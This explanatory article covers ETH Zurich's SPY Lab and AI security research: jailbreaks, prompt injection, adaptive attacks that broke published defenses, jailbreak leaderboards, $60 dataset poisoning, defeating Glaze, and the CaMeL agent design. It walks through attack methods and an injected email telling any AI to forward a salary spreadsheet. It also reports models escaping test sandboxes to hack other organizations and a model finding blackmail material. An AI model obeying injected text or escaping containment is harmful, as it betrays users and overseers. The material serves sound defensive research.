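# Florian Tramèr and SPY Lab on AI security and AI safety

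## Who is speaking, and what they mean by security and safety

Florian Tramèr is a computer scientist who leads the Secure and Private AI (SPY) Lab at ETH Zurich. The lab works in adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on machine learning systems and defenses against them. Its members have also written about what years of attacking these systems might teach people who worry about other risks from AI, such as a powerful system pursuing goals nobody gave it.

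Tramèr came to AI from computer security. His CV lists two degrees from EPFL in Lausanne and a doctorate at Stanford, from 2016 to 2021, where the cryptographer Dan Boneh supervised his thesis, *Measuring and Enhancing the Security of Machine Learning*. After a year at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, he joined ETH Zurich in 2022. In his Foresight Institute profile, *Florian Tramer*, he describes his subject as the worst-case behavior of large language models, the programs behind chatbots.

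SPY Lab describes itself in much the same way. It often works by "designing attacks that probe the worst-case performance of a system", and its stated aim is to understand the system and improve its safety. This is a security researcher's method with "safety" as the goal, and the lab does not explain in this description how the two relate.

Tramèr has ties to both AI security and AI safety. In 2024 he co-founded Invariant Labs, a Zurich company that works on the security of AI agents and lists him as an adviser. Such a company benefits when its customers worry about attacks, which is a reason to rely more on the lab's experiments than on its warnings. He is also a mentor at MATS, which trains newcomers to AI safety research, and takes part in a programme on trustworthy AI at the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences.

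### The record, and whose views it holds

Most of the lab's arguments appear in position papers with several authors, and some in blog posts. Tramèr speaks for himself in a handful of places. In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, he gave an hour-long interview to Zero Knowledge, a podcast about cryptography and blockchains, titled *Adversarial Machine Learning Research with Florian Tramèr*. He and the hosts discussed his work on privacy-focused blockchains, then ways of training a model on data that must stay private, and then why security would matter more as companies put models into production. In 2023 he discussed data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the material a model learns from, in *Just How Practical Are Data Poisoning Attacks?*, an episode of The MLSecOps Podcast, which is presented by the security vendor Protect AI. He also gave a short undated statement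 to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, on why he cares about existential safety.

In June 2026 Stanford hosted the first Real World AI Security conference, which Tramèr's group helped to launch. Tramèr gave a keynote titled "The Security Turing Test", and Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic also gave a keynote. Tramèr's doctoral student Edoardo Debenedetti spoke on evaluating and defending against prompt injection, an attack on AI systems that read other people's text.

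Carlini has written many papers with Tramèr and shares much of his outlook, but he is not a member of the lab, so views he expresses alone are his own. A joint paper contains what its coauthors agreed to argue together, but readers can't tell from it who wrote a given sentence or whether each coauthor would defend it alone. Javier Rando, whose 2025 post on jailbreaks comes up below, did his doctorate in the lab and has since moved to Anthropic.

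### The attacks

The best-known adversarial example is a photograph of a panda. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy, then at Google, took an image that a classifier labelled "panda" with 58% confidence and added a faint layer of what looks like static. The image still looks like the same panda to a person, but the classifier labelled it "gibbon" with 99% confidence.

To make the static, the researchers calculated for every pixel whether making it slightly brighter or slightly darker would increase the classifier's error, then moved it a tiny, fixed distance in that direction. Each change has little effect alone, but there are tens of thousands of them and they all increase the error. Random static of the same strength would almost never cause a misclassification. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets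 it wrong. A model can be very accurate on ordinary photographs and still fail on nearly every photograph that an attacker has prepared, so researchers distinguish typical accuracy from worst-case robustness, which is how well a system performs on the most damaging input an attacker can find.

What an attacker can find depends on their goal, knowledge and abilities, which a threat model specifies. In the panda example, the attacker wants a wrong label, knows the inner workings of the classifier, and can change each pixel only a little. A claim that a system is robust is meaningless without these details.

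With chatbots, the attacker usually wants forbidden text. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply anyway. Some jailbreaks are crude. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), Rando recalls that instructing early models never to refuse was enough. Others are closely related to the panda example. A method called GCG automatically searches for a string of characters to append to a request, and a string that works on one model often works on others.

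The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in a prompt injection. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model will read for the user, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. This can happen because a language model receives the user's request and the outside material as one run of text, with nothing that reliably marks which part has authority.

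Suppose a company gives its staff an AI assistant that reads and sends email. To stop injections, it adds a filter that scans incoming messages for suspicious instructions. That is a heuristic defense: tests and intuition support it, but no argument rules out a whole class of attacks. The natural way to test it is with an adaptive attack, one that somebody who knows how the filter works designs specifically to get past it. Alternatively, the company could have ordinary software, outside the model, block every file that the assistant tries to send to an address beyond the company. A stranger's email may still fool the assistant, but the file stays inside. This is security by design, building a system so that a successful attack on the model still cannot cause certain harms. (Only certain harms. The assistant could still send the file to the wrong colleague.)

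### Security and safety

In a post that mainly argues against routine jailbreak papers, Rando mentions the security and safety of language models and adds in parentheses that "these two are very different!" The post doesn't define either term, but its opening uses both. Rando writes that people want safe models, which neither cause harm nor help users do harm, and that developers deploy security features, usually refusal. On that reading, safety is the outcome, and security is whether the protection holds under attack. Rando is the post's only author, so the remark is Rando's, although Tramèr, Debenedetti and Carlini gave feedback on drafts.

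*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) discusses the two terms more fully. Debenedetti, a lab member, is one of its 25 authors and the only one from ETH Zurich; Tramèr is not an author. The paper defines safety as "preventing harm that a system might inflict upon the external environment" and security as "protecting the system itself against harm and exploitation from malicious external actors".

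Qi and colleagues add that safety work has mostly dealt with accidents, and security work with adversaries. They also point to a mathematical difference. If L(θ, x) is the damage that a model with settings θ does on input x, a safety engineer typically looks for the θ that minimizes the average of L over inputs from ordinary use. A security engineer looks for the θ that minimizes the maximum of L over the inputs an attacker can produce, where the attacker can respond to the engineer's choice of θ.

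Their most useful example is the old complaint about jailbreaks. A researcher gets a chatbot to explain how to build a bomb, and critics reply that the instructions are naive and impractical, so no one is in danger. Qi and colleagues accept that the safety hazard may be moderate. But the developer meant the system to refuse, and an attacker stopped it from doing so, which is a security failure even if the instructions are useless. They argue that studying the guardrail separately from today's harm prepares people for models whose output will be more dangerous. Their argument rests partly on a prediction, while the critics were describing the present, so both could be right in 2024. The prediction has held up well, since by late 2026 AI models had broken into the computer systems of outside organizations.

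In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) of Ohio State University distinguish the two by intent alone. They define AI safety as the property of a system that avoids "unintended harmful outcomes" despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use, and AI security as the property of a system that stays "resilient against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms, or operations".

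They explain the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may garble it, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message. Bob recomputes the number, and if the two don't match, he knows something went wrong. This works well against noise but is useless against Eve, an attacker who can rewrite the message and compute a new checksum. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key she shares with Bob, even if the damage is identical to what noise could cause.

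### One leak, seen twice

The email assistant can leak the same file in both ways. In one case, an employee asks it to summarize new mail. A stranger has written in one message that any AI reading it should forward the salary spreadsheet to an outside address, and the assistant does so. In the other, an employee asks the assistant to send the spreadsheet to Anna in accounting, but the assistant sends it to another Anna in the address book, who works for a client.

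For Lin and colleagues, Monday's leak is a security failure, because a person set out to cause it, and Tuesday's is a safety failure. Qi and colleagues would agree about Tuesday's, but they would say Monday's involves both, because the stranger's control over the assistant is a security failure and the harm to the people whose salaries leaked falls under safety. They describe this as a causal chain and conclude that security is often a precondition for safety. Lin and colleagues say much the same about attacks that lead to accidents, such as a hijacked car that crashes.

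In practice, a measured failure rate is more useful for predicting accidents than attacks. Suppose the assistant confuses two recipients once in every 100,000 messages, and the company handles 10,000 messages a day. The company can expect a misdirected message about every ten days and decide whether that is tolerable. The same figure for injected instructions would be almost useless, because an attacker who finds one wording that works will send it to every employee, and past mail can't be used to predict when that will happen.

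Intent separates attacks from accidents, but it is less useful for classifying flaws, because the same flaw can lead to both. If the stranger learns that the assistant confuses people with the same first name, she can set up an account as Anna and wait for it to repeat Tuesday's mistake. That would be an attack, even though the software hasn't changed. Lin and colleagues note that safety flaws can become security risks. They also write that security and safety can conflict, because openness about how a model works helps attackers as well as people looking for its mistakes, and training a model to withstand attacks may make it less accurate or less fair on ordinary inputs.

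Deliberate misuse is harder to classify as security or safety. In a talk at MIT, *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Debenedetti described how a language model, with no human help, searched Enron's published emails and found blackmail material, including an executive's affair. No one attacked the model, which did what its user wanted. Lin and colleagues classify intentional misuse as a security problem, but their definition refers to attacks on the AI system, and this was an attack on the executive. Under Qi and colleagues' definitions, it is a safety problem because the harm occurs outside the system.

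The definitions that best fit these cases overlap. AI security means protecting an AI system, and the people who rely on it, from anyone who deliberately tries to make it fail. AI safety means preventing harm from AI systems, whether or not anyone intends it. Monday's leak is then a failure of both, while Tuesday's leak and the blackmail are failures of safety. This definition of safety is broader than the traditional engineering one, and Qi and colleagues give a reason to state it explicitly. Academics may call for AI safety rules assuming these cover attacks, while officials who use the narrower definition leave attacks out. For example, a US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems excluded research on securing them against adversaries.

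A third term, alignment, means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. It became hard to separate from security in 2026, when several organizations disclosed that their own models had escaped poorly isolated test environments and compromised other organizations' systems. *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), which Boneh and more than 400 other scientists signed that October, notes that one can read these incidents as evidence for the importance of alignment or as a lapse in standard cybersecurity practice. The signatories ask for more work on both, and in the short term for developers to disconnect models with hacking skills from the internet. Lin and colleagues' definitions would make the escapes a matter of safety because no human attacker was involved, but the models still hacked other organizations, and disconnecting them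 from the internet is a security measure.

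## Why they expect attacks to beat defenses

Tramèr and his coauthors expect a determined attacker to get past most of the defenses that developers put around language models, mainly because the attacker moves second. Once a developer has released a defense, the attacker can study it for as long as they like and design an attack specifically for it. The developer also has to stop every attempt, since the attacker needs only one to work.

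Cryptographers have assumed since the nineteenth century that the attacker knows how the defense works, because the design of a widely used system rarely stays secret for long. Even an outsider can learn a lot about a filter by sending it messages and watching which ones get through.

An attacker's chance of success also depends heavily on how many attempts they get. Suppose a filter stops each attempt with 99% probability, independently of the others. The probability that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or 37%, so the attacker has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. If the company bans the attacker after 10 attempts, that chance falls to 1 − 0.99^10, or just under 10%.

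Real attempts are not independent, so an attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than this, and one who keeps sending the same failed message will do worse. The ban also works only if the attacker can't switch accounts, since ten accounts allow 100 attempts again. An attacker who hides instructions in a web page may have no account to ban.

### From pixels to harm

Attackers already had the advantage against image classifiers, where the rules were much clearer. Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that language models have made the defender's position worse. They say that researchers now study problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate, and warn that another decade of work may bring little meaningful progress.

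In the standard image problem, the attacker may change the brightness of each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, a limit written as 8/255. Such a small change can't turn a cat into a dog, so if the label changes, the classifier has made an error, and errors are easy to count. Real attackers don't have to respect the limit, but a classifier that fails under it is not robust, so the toy problem gave researchers a way to compare defenses. After ten years, researchers still largely haven't solved it.

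Jailbreaks have no limit on how much the attacker can change the input. Researchers needed one for images because the right label depends on the picture, and replacing a cat with a dog changes the label. A developer who doesn't want a model to explain how to make a nerve agent doesn't want it to do so for any prompt, so any text could be an attack. Sometimes researchers let the attacker retrain the model as well. It is also unclear which attacks should count. A user who pastes in a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it gets harmful output but hasn't found a meaningful weakness.

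The problem is harder to solve for text because text comes in discrete pieces. The makers of the panda image could calculate how to change each pixel slightly, but a word can't be changed by a small amount. Rando and colleagues write that automated searches for jailbreaks are inefficient, close to random search, and that people still find better ones by hand. This also hurts defenders, because a developer who can't generate the worst attacks automatically ends up training the model on attacks that are already known. Some image defenses come with a mathematical guarantee that no change within the limit will alter the label. Jailbreak defenses can't offer a similar guarantee without a limit on changes or a formal definition of harm.

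The missing definition also makes attacks harder to evaluate. Reading thousands of answers takes too long, so researchers usually have another language model judge whether each one is harmful. Many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is useless. An attack that works on the model can also cause the judge to label a harmful answer harmless, so the researchers record a successful attack as a failure.

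A defense can even pass the test by making the same mistakes as the judge. Suppose a judge flags 80 of every 100 harmful answers, and a developer installs the same judge as a filter. The filter blocks those 80 and lets the other 20 through to the attacker. When the researchers run the judge on those 20, it flags none of them, so they report an attack success rate of zero. A filter that is only similar to the judge also benefits, but less.

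### Twelve defenses, attacked again

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) describes serious attempts to break 12 existing defenses. Tramèr is one of the paper's 14 authors, most of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and it was published at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. For most of the defenses, the developers had originally claimed that almost no attacks succeeded. Developers had typically tested their defenses on a fixed list of known attacks, or with a general-purpose attack program that they hadn't adapted to the defense.

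Nasr and colleagues used a loop in which an attacker proposes some inputs, scores how close each comes to working, and uses the best ones to propose better ones. They automated this in three ways, which differ mainly in how the program improves its proposals. For each defense, they chose the method that seemed most likely to break it. They also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked by hand. They checked the apparent successes themselves to avoid counting attacks that had only fooled a judge.

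Adaptive attacks got past most of the 12 defenses more than 90% of the time. Two of the defenses add text to the prompt to keep the model on the user's task, for example by repeating the user's request after the untrusted material. On AgentDojo, a test for AI agents that Debenedetti, Tramèr and others built, the fixed attacks succeeded against these two defenses as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. So even the lab's own benchmark makes a defense look stronger than it is if nobody adapts the attacks. Another team had trained a model to resist injections and reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time. Adaptive attacks raised that rate to 96%.

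Separate filters did little better. Three of the four that Nasr and colleagues tested failed more than 90% of the time, including one from the vendor Protect AI. The fourth failed 71% of the time. Against MELON, a defense that relies on a hidden test, attackers did better when they knew the design. MELON runs the model a second time on a harmless dummy task and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions again, since an injection in the material probably caused them. Attacks written without knowledge of this test succeeded 76% of the time, and those written with full knowledge of it succeeded 95% of the time.

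These figures come from tests under conditions that favored the attacker. Nasr and colleagues assume the attacker has plenty of computing power. When testing filters, they gave the attacking program the filter's confidence score after each attempt and never banned it. They say they wanted to know whether each defense works, leaving aside how hard it is to break. That difficulty also matters to a company that watches its accounts and cuts off suspicious users.

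Their conclusion that a test can't prove a defense is robust doesn't depend on these choices. The best evidence a test can give is that someone who knows the defense tried as hard as possible to break it and failed. Other researchers increasingly accept this standard. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), a study of defenses that look for signs of a jailbreak inside the model, calls adaptive evaluation "a prerequisite for credible LLM-safety claims" and credits the method to earlier work by Tramèr and coauthors.

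### What another jailbreak is worth

The lab expects attacks to beat defenses, but in *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, Rando advises researchers against producing more jailbreaks. Rando regards jailbreaks as a tool for evaluating security features and, more broadly, for finding out how well developers can make models behave as intended. Early jailbreaks showed that refusal training fails when someone rephrases the input. Since then, Rando complains, academics have turned jailbreaking into another ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark on which research groups competed for small gains in accuracy.

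Rando compares this with the history of the buffer overflow, in which an attacker sends a program more data than it has reserved memory for, and the excess overwrites memory that controls what the program does next. After a famous early article explained the attack, the research that mattered introduced new ways to exploit the flaw, such as redirecting a program into code it had already loaded, or defenses, such as keeping a known value next to the vulnerable memory and stopping the program if that value changes. Security researchers didn't write hundreds of papers that each reported another overflow.

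By this standard, researchers learn very little from a role-play jailbreak that works 5% more often than the last one, because they already knew that role-play works on the model. With judges as unreliable as the ones Rando and colleagues describe, the gain may not be real. Rando points out that people still measure robustness with the original GCG search and ignore its slightly better successors.

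Small improvements to an attack matter more when a defense nearly works. If an attacker's chance of success per attempt rises from 1% to 6%, the chance of a breach within ten independent attempts rises from 10% to 46%. Rando's complaint is about models that everyone knows are vulnerable, and it is valid for those models. Nasr and colleagues also used known kinds of attack, but they used them on defenses that others believed worked, which exposed a flaw in how the field tests its work.

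### Are models getting harder to break?

Many people in the field think that defenses are improving. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that in testing at the UK government's AI Security Institute, the time needed to find a jailbreak rose for some models from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, though every system still had jailbreaks. More capable models were hardly more resistant than others, and Davies attributes the improvement to engineering effort.

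Rando and colleagues had already answered this point. They accept that newer models may be harder to attack, but say that the progress is mostly against typical attacks and that worst-case robustness has barely improved. Seven hours will deter a casual attacker, but not someone who is serious about building a weapon.

The best comparison of leading models so far is *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026), from FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley. The team collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,000 random attacks and 500 designed by an experienced tester. They tried these on requests for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. They call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of these areas, and they estimated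 the cost of finding one by random search.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, expert's attacks | Estimated cost to find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

FAR.AI concludes in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that "security today is a choice, not a limit of technology." Every weakness it found belongs to a known class with a known defense, and the two models that held up had more than a year of investment in layered safeguards. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI and has worked on robustness for a decade, was "until recently fairly bearish" about defenses, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode about the leaderboard.

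The leaderboard is good evidence about the two models that broke. If a fixed set of attacks succeeds for $58, an attacker needs to spend at most about $58, and a cleverer one may spend less. The result also matters to the developers of the other two models, because an attacker refused by one model can try another. Attackers need only one success, and this advantage grows when they have several models to try.

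The test shows much less about the models it did not break. Timm and colleagues left out every method that adapts to the target's responses, because running such a search for each model and request would have cost too much. Nasr and colleagues relied on those methods. The $14,000 is also a statistical lower bound, not the price of an attack that succeeded. By the usual rule of thumb, finding no working attack in 1,000 random draws suggests that fewer than about 0.3% of the possible attacks work. Timm and colleagues put the number of possible combinations above 100 million, so 0.3% would still be 300,000 working jailbreaks.

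Their automatic judge also adds uncertainty. When people checked a sample of 600 answers, they found that it had missed 24% of the real jailbreaks, and 33% of those in biology. If it missed biology jailbreaks at that rate throughout, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The judge may be better at recognizing very thorough answers, in which case the problem is smaller. False alarms were rare, at 2%, so the errors mostly make models look safer than they are. FAR.AI itself says the result is "not a certificate of safety".

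The leaderboard does support the view that layers of safeguards help against people who use known techniques and don't try very hard. Rando and colleagues don't deny this, but they object that outsiders can't properly test complicated, secret systems. Timm and colleagues compare layers to the engines of a plane, which can still land if one engine fails. But engines usually fail independently, whereas an attacker looks for an input that makes all the layers fail together. Three independent filters that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 0.1%, but three that miss the same 10% are no better than one. Nasr and colleagues combined several filters and found that they could still get through.

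Two other studies from 2026 did let the attacker adapt. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had language models attack AI agents built on leading models in 21 scenarios. The attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time on the first attempt and 8–19% of the time after 15 rounds, in which the attacker could read earlier responses and change course. Adaptation had a large effect, but the success rates were still far below the 90% that Nasr and colleagues reached against most published defenses. The comparison is rough, since the tasks differ and 15 rounds gives the attacker few attempts. Each defending model also started every round with no memory of the last, so it couldn't detect repeated attempts. Success rates also varied by scenario. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded only 8% of the time overall but 60% of the time in one scenario.

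*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defenses against an automated attacker that had hundreds of rounds to make a model reveal secrets. Given enough rounds, the attacker beat all the defenses that left the model to guard its own secrets. Just one survived, a small example of security by design, in which ordinary software checked each answer before the user could see it. It leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks.

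Another reply to Rando and colleagues is that the problems only look harder because researchers have moved from toy problems to real security. They grant that the limit on how much an attacker could change an image's pixels was artificial. But they think people who want scientific understanding should pick problems they can state exactly, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a defense is better than the last one. Preventing a model from leaking a secret is such a problem, because the testers know the secret and a program can look for it, while no one can write a similar check for harmful advice.

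### A cheap attack that nobody seemed to use

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), including Tramèr, showed how someone could have poisoned 0.01% of either of two large image datasets for $60, though attackers apparently hadn't done so.

As with filters, the attacker acts after the defender. Such a dataset is largely a list of web addresses. Its makers look at the images once and publish the list, and everyone who later trains a model on it downloads whatever is at those addresses by then. Some of the domains will have expired, so an attacker can find them in the list, buy them and put up different images. Wikipedia is vulnerable in a similar way. It publishes a downloadable snapshot twice a month, and an attacker who knows the timing can make an edit just before the snapshot, leaving the volunteer editors little time to undo it.

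In Fast Company Middle East's *You can poison AI datasets for just $60, a new study shows*, Tramèr said researchers had known for years that bad training data could make a model go badly wrong. He added, "And yet, this doesn't really seem to have happened, ever." In MIT Technology Review's *Three ways AI chatbots are a security disaster* (2023), he said such attacks were only a matter of time, because putting chatbots into online search gives attackers a strong economic incentive. He also discussed the subject that year on The MLSecOps Podcast. According to the abstract of his talk *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, defending against the attacks has real costs.

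Julian Togelius, an AI researcher at New York University, told Fast Company Middle East that he doubted the attack had many practical uses. The domains are cheap, but someone has to find the right ones, buy them and prepare material in the right format, and Togelius thought the effort would probably outweigh the benefit. The $60 covers only the domains, so it doesn't show whether he was right. Tramèr and his coauthors showed that an attacker could gain control of the data at a low price. Whether anyone would profit from using it was unknown, because in 2023 there were no known attackers to study.

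## Whether a defense that can be broken is worth having

Many artists worry that a stranger can teach an image model to copy their style. Forgers usually do this by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further on some of the artist's pictures. In March 2023, researchers at the University of Chicago released Glaze, a free tool meant to prevent this by making small changes to a picture before the artist posts it. Glaze's website gives the example of a realistic charcoal portrait that looks unchanged to people but resembles abstract art in the style of Jackson Pollock to an AI model, so the model learns the wrong style. The changes work like the static in the panda photograph, but the artist adds them in self-defense.

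SPY Lab's clearest public disagreement with other researchers is about Glaze. In June 2024 the lab published the blog post "Glazing over security", and Hönig, Rando, Carlini and Tramèr (2024) reported in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* that forgers could get around Glaze with ordinary software.

They took pictures by ten artists, five historical and five contemporary, and protected them with Glaze or one of two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. They fine-tuned a popular image model on 18 protected pictures per artist and used it to generate images of ten subjects. For comparison, they did the same with unprotected pictures. Paid online workers saw the two results side by side and chose the better image, or the one closer to the artist's style. Workers would choose the forgery made from protected art about half the time if a tool gave no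 protection, and almost never if it worked very well.

The most effective attack was "noisy upscaling". The forger adds random noise to the protected picture and gives it to an upscaler, a model trained to enlarge pictures and remove noise. As it redraws the picture, the upscaler also removes much of what Glaze added. Glaze's makers had tested upscaling on compressed pictures and reported that the protection survived. Hönig and colleagues used noise instead of compression. For the typical artist, the workers then chose the forgery more than 40% of the time, whichever tool had protected the art.

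Glaze did worse than expected even when nobody tried to remove it. With a standard training program, workers preferred the forgery 30% of the time, while the tests in Glaze's original paper imply at most 10%. Glaze still gives some protection against a forger who doesn't try to remove it, since 30% is well below the 50% that would mean no protection.

The workers weren't artists. Most of the artists Hönig and colleagues approached were reluctant to join a study that shows the limits of these tools. The researchers argue that ordinary people buy art too, so a forgery that convinces them can cost an artist money.

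### A picture can't be protected twice

The artist has to act first. Once a forger has saved a picture, its protection never changes, and the forger can wait for better tools. The Glaze team released version 2.0 after the study ended, and Hönig and colleagues found that their methods still worked against it. The Glaze team then wrote version 2.1 to resist these methods, but it doesn't protect pictures that artists had already posted. An artist can replace the file on a website but can't recall copies saved by a forger or an internet archive, and older, weakly protected pictures help a forger a great deal.

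Attackers did get better tools. The University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say* (2025) describes LightShed, a method that detects these changes, works out how the protection tool made them and removes them from the picture.

### The Glaze team's reply

The Glaze team thanked the researchers for their tests and for sharing the results before publication, and confirmed that the attack had a significant effect on version 1. But it disagreed about the implications, arguing that virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters are all useful without a guarantee. Forgers harm artists every day, the team wrote, so a tool can do a lot of good even if someone later breaks it and the team has to repair it. The team believes most artists understand this and will protect their pictures again as needed.

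It also pointed out that noisy upscaling destroys detail. The upscaler guesses at parts of the picture, so removing more of Glaze also removes more of the artist's style, especially in faces, textured work and high-contrast pictures. This objection is only partly convincing. The team had first tested its own version of the attack, and later acknowledged that the researchers' code produced better images. The workers in the study also judged finished forgeries, so their choices already reflect any loss of quality. The attack did work less well on some artists, but the tools don't let artists check whether they are among them.

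The comparison with spam filters is weaker because past spam hardly matters once a company improves its filter. Updating Glaze protects an artist's future pictures, but a forger can still learn the style from the ones already published.

According to the Glaze team, the paper's key message is that nobody should release tools that others may break, and that "imperfect protection is worse than no protection at all". Hönig and colleagues make a narrower claim, that insecure tools may mislead artists into believing it is safe to release their work, leaving them "in a worse situation than if they had been more cautious" with no protection. This harm occurs only if the tool leads an artist to take a risk. Someone who would have posted the same pictures anyway loses only a little image quality. The team's reading has some basis, though, because Hönig and colleagues also ask that users of widely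 publicized tools get "exceptionally high degrees of confidence in their efficacy", a standard that most spam filters would not meet.

Glaze's makers have been fairly open about its limits. In *Glaze* (2023), which introduced the tool, they wrote that they were "under no illusion" that it would stay future-proof, and hoped it would help until laws caught up. Shawn Shan, one of its makers, compared it to an imperfect firewall in ABC News' *Artists are taking things into their own hands to protect their work*. The website is less consistent. It calls Glaze "not a permanent solution", but the page that lists the noisy upscaler as a known attack also tells artists that adding noise doesn't break Glaze. Hönig and colleagues found that noise alone weakened the protection considerably.

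### Protecting the most exposed record

An average over ten artists doesn't show how safe any one of them is. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) found a similar problem in how researchers test privacy in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*.

A model can memorize some of its training data, so an attacker may be able to tell whether a particular record was in it. If a hospital trained the model only on patients with one disease, learning that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis. Researchers usually measure the share of training records an attacker can identify while wrongly flagging at most 0.1% of other records. On a standard collection of small photographs, the attack identified 4%. Aerni and colleagues then used 20,000 trained models to measure each photograph separately, and found that the attack identified the most exposed one 99.9% of the time.

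They also invented an absurd "defense" to show how much an average can mislead. It reveals whether one particular person is in the data and nothing about anyone else. With 50,000 records, this adds at most 0.002 percentage points to the attacker's overall success rate, so the defense passes the usual test even though that person has no privacy.

Aerni and colleagues retested five defenses that had no proofs. They adapted the attack to each defense and aimed it at records, such as mislabeled photographs, designed to be as exposed as the most vulnerable real ones. The defenses leaked roughly ten times as much as earlier tests had suggested.

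All five did worse than DP-SGD, a training method that limits how much any single record can influence the model and then adds random noise. DP-SGD can be proven to satisfy differential privacy, which means that, apart from a small technical allowance, an attacker's rate of correct identifications is at most e^ε times the rate of false ones. More noise makes ε smaller. With ε = 1 and a false rate of 0.1%, the correct rate is at most 0.27%. With ε = 8 the limit is 298%, which has no effect because a rate can't exceed 100%.

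To match the accuracy of the five defenses, Aerni and colleagues had to run DP-SGD with so little noise that its privacy proof became meaningless. DP-SGD still protected the most exposed records better than those defenses did. Tramèr and his coauthors therefore think a defense can be useful without a proof, and they note that AES, a widely used cipher, has none either. They object to defenses that look good only because their makers tested them badly.

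### Limiting what a fooled model can do

Lab members favor security by design for AI agents. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025), Debenedetti, Tramèr and coauthors from IBM, Google, Invariant Labs and elsewhere doubt that an agent that can do any task will be reliably safe while it runs on current kinds of language models. They suggest building agents that can do less, so that untrusted text can't trigger a harmful action.

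They describe six designs, including these four:

| Design | What the agent gives up | What hidden instructions can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Pick from a fixed list of actions and never see the results | Anything not on the list | Nothing |
| Have a separate model read each document and answer only yes or no | Tasks that don't split up this way | Get the attacker's own document misjudged |
| Fix the steps before reading anything | Tasks where the next step depends on what the agent reads | Change the content of a step, such as the text of an email |
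| Write a program first, and have a model without tools read untrusted text | Steps that the program didn't provide for | Change the content of a step, unless other rules prevent it |

How much usefulness an agent loses to this defense depends on its job. An email assistant loses little, because it shouldn't choose its next action based on a stranger's message anyway. An agent that answers questions from a database loses more, since it can no longer use the results to decide whether to search again.

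CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Tramèr and coauthors introduced in 2025, follows the last of these designs. Suppose an employee asks an assistant to email the budget to the client whose address is in the meeting notes. CaMeL uses two language models. The privileged model sees the employee's request and a description of the available tools, and writes a short program before anything opens the notes:

```
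notes = read_file("meeting notes")
address = quarantined_model("Find the client's email address", notes)
budget = read_file("budget")
send_email(to=address, attachment=budget)
```

Ordinary software runs the program line by line. The quarantined model reads the notes and returns an address, but it can't use any tools. The privileged model never receives the notes or the address.

Suppose a stranger has added a line to the notes telling any AI to forward the salary spreadsheet to her. The line may change the quarantined model's output, but the program has no step that opens the spreadsheet, so the spreadsheet isn't forwarded. If she instead writes that the client's address has changed and gives her own, the program runs as planned and is about to send her the budget.

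CaMeL has a second protection for this case. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper that extends the system, explains that CaMeL labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before a tool runs, the software checks those labels against the company's rules. The stranger isn't allowed to read the budget, so the software blocks the email. But if the employee had asked to send her boss a summary of the notes, the stranger could still have changed what the summary said.

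### What CaMeL costs, and where it fails

The lab's AgentDojo benchmark has 97 tasks in simulated settings such as email, banking and travel booking. Testers hide instructions in the material an agent reads, then record whether it finished the user's task and whether it obeyed the attacker. An agent protected by CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in the first version of the CaMeL paper and 77% in the revised version, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

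In *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), Tallam and Miller, of the company SentinelAI, blame many of the failures in the first version of CaMeL on rules that treat all untrusted data as equally dangerous. They also list practical problems. Someone has to write rules for every tool, and a large company may have hundreds. If the system asks for confirmation too often, people approve requests without reading them. CaMeL also trusts whatever the user enters, including malicious text the user has copied from elsewhere.

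A program can also leak information without breaking any rule. If it visits a web page once for every unit of a secret number, anyone who can count the visits learns the number. CaMeL is slow, partly because it has to write whole programs. *ToolFence* (2026) found it significantly slower than simple filters on AgentDojo.

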